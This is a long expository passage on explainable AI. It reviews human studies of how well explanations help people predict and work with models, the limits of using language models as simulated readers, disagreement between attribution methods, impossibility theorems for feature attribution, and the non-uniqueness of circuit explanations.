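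Martens and colleagues cite research suggesting that non-experts remember narratives more easily and process them faster than scientific descriptions. This helps the reader, but a story can also hide gaps in their understanding. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. They asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and the ratings dropped after people tried to write out how each one worked.

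The illusion was much weaker for film plots, where people judged fairly accurately how well they could retell them. This may be part of the problem with narrative explanations. A refused applicant who can retell the story of the long repayment period and the low bank balance rightly feels they know it well, and could easily mistake that for knowing how the model works. They could check by trying to predict what the model would do with a 36-month loan.

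## How well do people understand a model after seeing an explanation?

An applicant who tries to predict how the model would treat a 36-month loan is taking a test of simulatability. Many experiments on explanations measure something else, and their results are easy to confuse. Suppose a loan officer has just read an explanation of the lender's model from the first section. The officer may be able to predict which applicants the model will approve. They may be able to state its rule, that income decides the outcome for applicants under 30 and missed payments decide it for everyone else. They may make better lending decisions with the model's help, or they may just feel that they understand it.

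An officer can achieve one of these without the others. If the model is usually right about who repays, someone who copies its answers will make good decisions without knowing its rule. Someone who has seen hundreds of its decisions may predict the next one well but be unable to say how.

### Early experiments on prediction

In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether five explanation methods helped people predict the outputs of models for text and tables. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases, and people's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

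In 2022, Julien Colin and others ran a similar test with heatmaps. Participants studied heatmaps alongside an image classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for new images. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this experiment and several others. It reports that heatmaps with better faithfulness scores did not clearly help people more, and seemed to help less on some datasets.

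These results are hard to interpret because the methods differed in other ways, such as how complicated their heatmaps looked. People can also recognise most photographs without help. In another experiment that Baer and colleagues describe, participants often classified images correctly even when the heatmaps highlighted the wrong places.

Three other teams gave people deliberately wrong explanations during tasks such as identifying birds or solving logic puzzles, and found that people did worse at the tasks. But the teams didn't measure whether people understood the model.

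### Heatmaps at four levels of correctness

Baer and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid these problems. Their 200 participants, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, looked at wavy lines on unlabelled axes. Each line was random except for one stretch, 15% of its length, where the researchers had added either a peak, which put the line in Class A, or a valley, which put it in Class B. The random parts had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to find by eye. A heatmap over the line highlighted that stretch but didn't show which class it indicated.

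Participants had to predict how an AI would classify each line, and guessing would be right half the time. The researchers used a rule of their own in place of a real AI, so they knew exactly what a correct heatmap would look like. One group saw heatmaps that highlighted the correct stretch of the line. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted area sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the correct stretch. Everyone made 20 practice predictions, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback.

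| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy in the test | Could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

The drop in accuracy between 100% and 70% correctness is statistically significant. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. The difference in accuracy between 100% and 85% correctness could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a real drop of more than ten percentage points.

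The average scores don't show the split within the groups. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 people got at least 80% of the test right, while many others did hardly better than guessing. With the two worst kinds of heatmap, nobody got more than 75%. Making the heatmaps less correct mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

If real explanations behave the same way, a researcher could make an explanation considerably more faithful without helping any reader. However, the percentages don't carry over directly, because real heatmaps can be wrong in ways other than being shifted to one side, and the usual measures of faithfulness use different scales. Every group saw some kind of heatmap, so we can't tell whether the bad ones misled people or just didn't help.

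### Why correct heatmaps left many people near chance

Baer and colleagues say they can't tell from their data why so many people failed with a perfectly correct heatmap, but they suggest possible reasons. The most important is probably that the heatmap highlights part of a line without showing what matters about it. Participants had to compare the highlighted parts of many lines and notice that peaks and valleys distinguished the classes. Of the 51 people shown fully correct heatmaps, 31 named something else, such as the line's overall trend or the position of the highlighted area.

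The abstract task made this harder. A cardiologist looking at a highlighted part of a heart trace would have some idea of which shapes matter, but nobody has such knowledge about random lines. Some people may not have understood what the heatmap was for. When asked about the AI's rule, 23 people across the four groups, including six in the fully correct group, described only the heatmap, for example by saying that it "focused on the hot areas". The study was also run online, and some participants may not have tried very hard.

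People who predicted well could not always state the rule. Of the 23 best predictors in the fully correct group, only 12 could state it, while nine described a wrong pattern and two described none. Those 11 may have learned to associate certain shapes with each class without being able to put this into words, or they may have learned to use the heatmap without forming a correct idea of how the AI worked.

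In that group, 12 of the 14 people who stated the rule were also among the best predictors. Stating the rule was less closely tied to good predictions in the 85% group, where only 8 of the 17 who stated it got at least 80% right. The researchers counted even a brief mention of "peaks" as correct, so some of the 17 may have understood less than their answers suggest.

### Feeling that one understands

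In the fully correct group, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% group 40% agreed, and in the 55% group 37% did, although their groups' predictions were close to guesses and only six of these 98 people could state the rule.

People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how accurate the people themselves were. In the fully correct group, ratings and accuracy were weakly to moderately correlated (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question). In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. Even with correct heatmaps, the ratings of people who scored below 80% were almost unrelated to their scores. This comparison includes only 28 people, but it suggests that self-reports are least informative about people who have failed to understand. In the study of GPT-4's self-explanations described earlier, readers' confidence also rose much more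 than their accuracy.

Trust is another popular measure. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of about 0.19 between the explainability of AI systems and people's trust in them. They call this moderate in their abstract, but it is weak on the scale they use. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability would account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. The results also differed widely between studies.

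A stronger correlation would not necessarily be good, because an explanation that reveals a serious flaw in a model should reduce people's trust in it.

### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also understand an explanation correctly and then draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a disease:

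| Explanation | What it shows | What people might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Importance chart | How much each input matters to the model overall | How an input affects a prediction |
| Decision map | How one person's prediction changes with two of the inputs | That these two inputs matter most |
| Counterfactual | A small change that would alter one person's prediction | That the inputs it mentions matter most |
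| The model itself | The complete equation or decision tree | The combined effect of several inputs |

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to determine whether only one of them was true. For instance, an importance chart can't show whether raising someone's BMI and insulin would increase their predicted risk, because its bars don't show the direction of each feature's effect.

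On statements that the explanation settled, 85% of participants were right with the decision map and 68% with the importance chart, compared with 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. Participants did much worse on statements it didn't settle. The best result was 39%, for the counterfactual, only slightly better than choosing one of the three answers at random. The two easiest explanations, the map and the importance chart, both did significantly worse than that.

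People who were good at reading what the explanations showed were no better at recognising what the explanations left out. People who wrongly thought they could infer something tended to be more confident than those who realised they couldn't. This difference was significant for the importance chart and the model itself, but not for the other two.

The models were simple enough to explain exactly, so all the explanations were perfectly faithful and the mistakes came from how people interpreted them. But the experiment used only one unsupported statement per explanation, so the exact percentages depend on how tempting the researchers made each statement. The researchers suggest stating an explanation's limits or adding a second explanation that covers what the first leaves out.

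### Charts, plots and text

The four explanations in that experiment differed in content as well as format. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) kept the content the same and compared three ways of drawing it. The SHAP values explained a model's prediction of a Boston house price. A bar chart shows each value as a separate bar. A waterfall plot places the bars end to end, from the average price to the predicted price. A force plot groups the positive values on one side of the prediction and the negative values on the other.

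Across two experiments, 546 people answered questions about the size and direction of each input's effect, and about how the effects add up. The researchers expected people to do better with waterfall plots, which are designed to show how effects add up, but people did equally well with plain bars. They seemed to do worse with force plots. The results did not depend on people's skills or experience. These questions tested whether people could read a chart, which is easier than predicting what the model would do with a different house.

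*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compared charts with text as ways to explain QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. The participants were members of the public and medical students. One explanation was a chart of SHAP values. The other, Occlusion-1, changes one input at a time to a healthy baseline value and reports how much the estimated risk changes. Participants saw Occlusion-1 either as a chart or as a list of sentences.

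Participants felt they understood Occlusion-1 better than SHAP, and they trusted it more. But when the researchers took format into account, only the text version beat the SHAP chart. They concluded that people mostly preferred the text, not the method. Similarly, in the comparison of videos with written summaries of game-playing agents, people preferred the text but did no better with it. Rago and colleagues mention a study in which non-experts instead preferred pictures, but often misinterpreted them.

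One example shows how easily readers could misread the sentences. QCancer gave a 65-year-old smoker a 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or oesophagus. According to the text, difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.8 percentage points, age by 28.7, indigestion by 22.1, heavy smoking by 17.7 and loss of appetite by 11.3, while her BMI reduced it by 2.2.

Each of these figures is correct by itself, but they add up to about 108 points, more than three times the total risk, because the inputs interact. Without the difficulty swallowing, for example, the estimate would be only about 1%, even with all the other risk factors. A reader could easily mistake this Occlusion-1 list for a breakdown of the risk into separate parts, like the one SHAP provides.

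### When explanations help experts

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that explanations can improve people's work. Workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects, such as missing components. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. In both experiments, everyone saw an AI's score for each image, and some participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the score.

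| | Factory: score only | Factory: with heatmap | Radiology: score only | Radiology: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images with a problem and the accuracy on images without one. The AIs alone scored 95.6% in the factory task and 82.2% in radiology, so people with heatmaps did slightly better than the AI on average. They also worked about as fast as people without heatmaps.

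Senoner and colleagues chose tasks in which an expert can check the AI's claim by looking at the highlighted spot. If the heatmap marks a corner of a circuit board, a worker who knows circuit boards can see almost at once whether a component is missing there, without knowing how the AI works. Baer and colleagues' participants also had the right place highlighted, but they didn't know what they were looking for. Senoner and colleagues' experiment measured only the quality of the factory workers' inspections, so the workers may have understood the AI no better than Baer and colleagues' participants did.

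The explanation also has to add something useful. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which an AI helped people classify texts. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when the task was to detect deception, but made little difference when it was to judge whether a text was positive or negative. According to the analysis, the explanations in the second task contained little useful information beyond what people already had. This is plausible because most readers can recognise a negative review without help, but few are good at detecting lies.

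### Following an AI that is wrong

The bottom row of the table shows a risk of using heatmaps. The factory workers with heatmaps were better at noticing the AI's mistakes, but the radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of them. The radiologists followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Researchers call following an AI when it is wrong "overreliance".

The radiologists' balanced accuracy still rose because they raised fewer false alarms. Both groups detected 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, but the averages imply that the group with heatmaps correctly cleared about 77% of the X-rays without lesions, compared with about 68% for the other group. The same tendency to follow the AI could have made the results worse if it had been less accurate.

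Earlier research on overreliance is mixed. Baer and colleagues cite several experiments in which explanations made people more likely to follow an AI whether or not it was right, and several others in which explanations reduced overreliance. The difference between the factory and the hospital suggests one reason. A missing component is usually obvious once someone looks in the right place, but a faint shadow on an X-ray may be ambiguous, and a heatmap could make it seem more suspicious than it is.

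### Averages over many experiments

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined the results of 27 articles about classification tasks, measuring the differences between groups' average scores in standard deviations to make them comparable. People who had an AI's predictions with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people without any help, but only 0.09 higher than people who had the predictions alone.

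An effect of 0.09 is very small. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an explanation does better than about 54% of people without one, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. Most of the benefit of these systems seems to come from the predictions.

Even an effect of 0.09 may be an overestimate, because studies with a high risk of bias found an effect of 0.28, while those with a low risk found only 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero. Haag also found no significant differences between types of explanation. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02.

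These averages are compatible with the large improvement at the factory because they combine tasks where an explanation helps with tasks where it adds nothing. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with heatmaps, found that the results depended strongly on the AI's accuracy and surprisingly little on the properties of the explanations.

In another meta-analysis, published in 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues set a higher standard by comparing people working with an AI to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Across 74 studies, the combination did worse on average, and explanations did not change this.

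Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, suspected that people had had too little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. They therefore reanalysed the 74 studies on a scale similar to Haag's. When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together scored 0.31 below the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination scored 0.30 above it.

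The idea makes sense, because feedback lets people discover which explanations go with wrong answers. But the evidence is tentative. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none randomly assigned whether people received it. The 95% interval for the positive result runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. Feedback is not always enough, since everyone in Baer and colleagues' experiment received it during practice.

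The meta-analyses may be weak evidence about explanations of the most advanced models. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in 2022, found that most experiments with people used simple models, and that few tested how non-experts understand explanations of complex neural networks.

### Language models in place of human readers

Experiments with people take a lot of time and money, so many researchers test explanations on language models instead, which they call automated simulatability. But a good score doesn't show that the language model used the explanations.

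Poché and colleagues examined this problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used classifiers that sort texts, such as film reviews by sentiment or short biographies by profession. A language model, the simulator, received a task description, some examples with the classifier's answers, and explanations. It then had to predict the classifier's answers for new texts. The classifier misclassified half of these texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct category would score 50%.

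The researchers also tested simulators that received only the description and the category names, with no examples or explanations. On several datasets, these scored above 70%. To reach 70%, a simulator has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even if it matches all the correct answers. This is possible because different models often make mistakes on the same texts. For example, the simulator and the classifier could both label a surgeon's biography as a physician's because it sounds like one.

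Adding explanations helped three of the four simulators slightly, but the fourth, an older Llama model, did worse with them. The quality of the explanations seemed to matter little. In one test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for dentists with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another gave "Professor" and "Faculty", yet both methods scored 71.2% on average. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores.

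Poché and colleagues infer that the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves, but don't claim that they ignored the explanations completely. The benefit of the explanations was clearest for an emotion dataset with easily confused categories, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators could rely less on their own judgement.

An earlier protocol replaced the categories' names with labels such as "Class_0" to prevent this shortcut. The simulator then has to work out from the examples and explanations what each label means. But an explanation can then score well just by revealing the category's name. Poché and colleagues tested this with an explanation that consists only of the real name, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0". It contains no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons, yet it scored higher than every real method they compared it with. Removing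 the exact names from explanations would not fully solve the problem, because a synonym or a description could also give the answer away.

They recommend using more cases the classifier gets wrong, testing several simulators, and always comparing against the empty explanation. If a new method doesn't score higher than the empty explanation, its score may come from leaked labels.

People can take the first shortcut too, as they did when they recognised photographs despite poor heatmaps. Baer and colleagues prevented this with meaningless lines, but a language model's knowledge is much broader than a person's, so it is harder to find a task it knows nothing about. Even a well-designed test with language models can't show how people will react to an explanation, such as whether a factory worker will look at the highlighted component or whether a reader will feel sure of a conclusion that the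 chart doesn't support.

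## Can partial explanations be combined into one coherent account?

Each kind of explanation covers only part of a model, so it seems sensible to use several together. A set of explanations is coherent if its parts fit together and true if they match what the model does, and it can be either one without the other.

For example, the lender's model from the first section approves a 45-year-old who earns 60,000, because the applicant has missed no payments. A chart of conditional Shapley values might give income a long bar, since people with higher incomes tend to miss fewer payments. A researcher might find an internal feature for high earners that is active but has no effect on this decision. A language model might then write that the loan was approved because of the applicant's steady earnings. All three explanations would suggest that income led to the approval, when the actual reason was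 the lack of missed payments.

True statements can also seem to conflict. "Income decides the outcome" is true of this model for applicants under 30, and "income makes no difference" is true for everyone else. Someone who wants a consistent account might discard one of the statements instead of adding the missing age condition to both.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, cite research suggesting that people prefer explanations that combine separate observations into a single narrative. Because connected stories are persuasive, readers can easily mistake coherence for truth.

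### Methods that disagree about the same output

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used feature attributions. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same output, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, and they were more concerned when methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

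The researchers then compared six methods, four of which use gradients. The other two are KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for slightly altered inputs. One test used a neural network trained to predict criminal defendants' risk scores from seven facts about them. The scores came from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. In a test with a news article classifier, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

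For images, how closely the methods agreed depended on what they scored. LIME and KernelSHAP scored large patches of each photograph, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

In a separate study, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient × input only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned whether an explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, which may not be faithful to the model. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements between explanations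 in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring something like faithfulness.

Sarpong and Commey argue that many of these differences are not real conflicts, because the methods calculate different quantities. For a 25-year-old who earns 60,000, the gradient for income is zero, but the Shapley value is positive because many other incomes are too low for approval. Both values are correct. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same units and make the same comparison before concluding anything from a disagreement.

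*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreements between explanations to how methods fill in missing inputs and handle interactions. It looks for regions of the input space where the explanations agree. In the lender's model, for instance, separating applicants at age 30 would remove much of the disagreement about income.

Models can also be trained so that explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes this agreement one of the training goals. The resulting model might be easier to explain, but the agreement is then weak evidence that the explanations are true, because the training rewarded it.

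Explanations produced by the same method can conflict if they come from different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the three most important inputs, and 8.0% had none of the three in common. In some cases, sex was among the top three for one model but not the other, so an auditor would suspect discrimination in only one of them. Each explanation was right about its own model, so a merged explanation would not accurately describe either model.

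*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result, that a ranking of correlated inputs can't be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a lender records both monthly and yearly income, which contain almost the same information. Two training runs might produce equally good models, one relying more on monthly income and the other on yearly income. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to differ between them, so it can't be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is not to rank the two inputs against each other, which makes the ranking incomplete.

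### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether attributions can reveal how an output would change if one input changed. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have:

- A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for a set of comparison cases, called the baseline.
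- A method is linear if, whenever a model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get by itself.

Imagine two models that score loan applicants only by income. We want to know whether someone who earns 50,000 would get a better score by earning a little more:

| | Score at 45,000 | Score at 50,000 | Score at 55,000 | Average score of all applicants | Attribution to income at 50,000 |
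|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Since income is the only input, completeness requires its attribution to be 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 in both models. But earning more helps in model A and hurts in model B. We can always construct such a pair by choosing the scores near 50,000 and then adjusting the scores of people with very different incomes until the averages match. By linearity, the argument also applies to models with several inputs.

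The theorem states this as a limit on any rule for telling the two kinds of model apart from the attribution:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Here specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of recognising a model like A, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance of recognising one like B. Flipping a coin gives 1/2 for each, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

This requires two assumptions. First, some comparison cases must lie outside the range we are asking about, such as people who earn less than 45,000 or more than 55,000. Second, the possible models must be flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and quite differently outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size usually are. If we know that a model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply, and most attribution methods describe the model correctly.

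Combining several methods doesn't necessarily help. Models A and B get the same attribution from every complete and linear method with the same baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients could therefore agree perfectly, and we still wouldn't know whether a pay rise would help.

The theorem covers the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on two tasks: deciding whether to raise or lower an input, and detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler methods such as gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images no method did much better than guessing.

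To study changes larger than the tiny ones a gradient describes, the researchers recommend running the model repeatedly. Scoring the applicant at 45,000, 50,000 and 55,000 distinguishes model A from model B without any attribution.

### Two circuits that pass the same test

Explanations of a model's internal mechanism have a similar problem, called non-identifiability, which means the usual tests can't single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A model has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal parts, A and B, that each copy X. The output is 1 if A or B is 1.

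A passes the usual sufficiency test alone, because the output stays the same if we switch off B, and B passes it alone too. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help because they are equally small. But we can tell them apart by forcing A to take a particular value:

| Test | Full model | Circuit with only A | Circuit with only B | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
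| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, A forced to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts matches the full model every time, so combining partial evidence works here. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar benefit from combining two kinds of intervention, breaking parts of a model and restoring parts in a broken one. Either intervention alone can miss important parts, depending on how the circuit works. If either of two parts is enough to produce the output, breaking one changes nothing, but restoring one repairs the output. If the model needs both parts, restoring only one doesn't repair the output, but breaking one destroys it.

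To test how far the problem extends, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

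They also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that carried out its steps. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed a causal intervention test perfectly. Across the two, 159 different assignments of steps to neurons did so. So even with interventions, they couldn't tell which algorithm the network used.

In further experiments, as hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving any parts out.

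Some evidence now comes from larger models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined groups of neurons in language models from three families by testing every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that language models can have several circuits that overlap little but are all faithful to the same behaviour. A large network has so many possible sets of connections that some very different ones have almost the same combined effect.

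*Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that researchers can get a substantially different circuit by replacing their examples with equivalent ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, which suggests that they don't all describe the same mechanism. An auditor who relies on one attribution graph should therefore find out whether other reasonable choices would have led to the same conclusion.

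### Does there have to be one true account?

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the field relies too much on intuition. A striking picture can make people feel that they understand a network even if the picture is inaccurate, and researchers can see in it what they expect to see. Leavitt and Morcos would still use intuition, but to form hypotheses that a test could prove wrong.

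Checking an account's predictions is a good way to detect accounts that are coherent but false. If the model approved the 45-year-old's loan because of steady earnings, it should refuse the same person with an income of 12,000. It approves them, so the account is wrong, however many explanations supported it. But such tests can only rule accounts out, and more than one may pass, as all 159 of Méloux and colleagues' assignments passed theirs.

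Some philosophers argue that an explanation doesn't have to be true. Physicists learn a lot from imagining surfaces without friction, and a simplified account of a model might be useful in the same way. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) points out that scientific explanations traditionally have to be true. He argues that our understanding of AI models shouldn't depend on finding explanations that meet scientific standards.

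*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) defends a limited version of this view, accepting that simplified explanations can give people some grasp of a model as a whole. On a strict view, however, understanding why a model produced an output requires knowing how it actually did so, not just how it could have.

Judging explanations by their usefulness is risky because false ones can be useful too. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) asks why we shouldn't give cancer doctors a hypnotising explanation if the aim is only to make them trust an AI. Idealisation seems easier to defend when the purpose is to predict the model and the reader knows where the simplification fails. Physicists know when they can't ignore friction, but explanations of AI models often come without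 warnings about where they fail.

Others expect to need several accounts. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) draws on the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for understanding a system that processes information. For the lender's model, we could ask what problem it solves (predicting who will repay), what procedure it follows (the two rules), and how the network physically carries out that procedure. The answers are different but compatible. Biecek and colleagues add that understanding a system at one level may not mean understanding it at another. Doctors, for example, used aspirin for over seven decades before anyone discovered how it worked.

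In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want methods that track how descriptions of a network at different scales relate to each other and limit the influence of the details each one leaves out. For example, a small sparse autoencoder may have one feature for scientists, which a larger one splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and others. The researchers don't expect to find a single correct way to simplify a network.

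This resolves some apparent conflicts, but not the ones in the XOR network, where Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and type of simplification. People who only want to predict the output can use any of these explanations. Which one is right matters more to people who want to change an intermediate step, because the explanations disagree about what the steps are and where they happen.

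### Putting explanations side by side

*Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko, 2026) describes an interface that helps users find conflicts between explanations. The demonstration uses a random forest that classifies the movements of fishing vessels, such as trawling or moving forward, with 97% accuracy. The interface overlays heatmaps from up to three attribution methods with squares whose size indicates how many of the 9,515 rules extracted from the forest use a given range of values.

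The methods mostly agreed, especially that high speed indicates forward movement, but they gave conflicting results for the curvature of a vessel's path. TreeSHAP, which calculates Shapley values from the structure of the trees, showed low curvature as evidence against forward movement, while KernelSHAP, LIME and the rules showed it as evidence for forward movement. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues favoured the majority result because a vessel moving forward should have a fairly straight path.

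The interface was useful here because someone who had used only TreeSHAP wouldn't have noticed the problem. The way they resolved it is less convincing, because they relied on knowledge of ships to judge how the model should work, and an accurate model can still use an input in a strange way. They also suggest that TreeSHAP may have picked up a complex interaction. A better test would be to change the curvature in real cases, keep the other inputs the same, and see how the model's output changes. Since TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, it would also help to check whether the two methods filled in missing inputs in the same way.

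*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares three kinds of highlighting: single words, pairs of words, and pairs of phrases. The reader in its simulatability test is another language model, trained on texts with the highlights added. Pairs of phrases helped most overall, while single words often did better on comprehensiveness, the test that removes the highlighted text. The thesis suggests combining the three kinds to get the advantages of each. But each reader received only one kind, so the results don't show how much a combination would help.

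The thesis does combine explanations in another way: it uses highlights to guide a language model as it writes prose. The test was similar to those with hints, but used inserted words that changed the model's answer. Guided explanations did better than unguided ones, though the improvement varied between datasets. Prose based on highlights will tend to agree with them, so their agreement is not independent evidence that either is right. Gaps in the highlights can also carry over into the prose.

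In one of its experiments, people saw a claim, a language model's verdict on it and, in some conditions, a written explanation. They could also open two passages of evidence. Most participants (64%) opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. Some used the passages to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. The evidence helped participants judge whether a verdict was right, but it couldn't show how the model had reached it.
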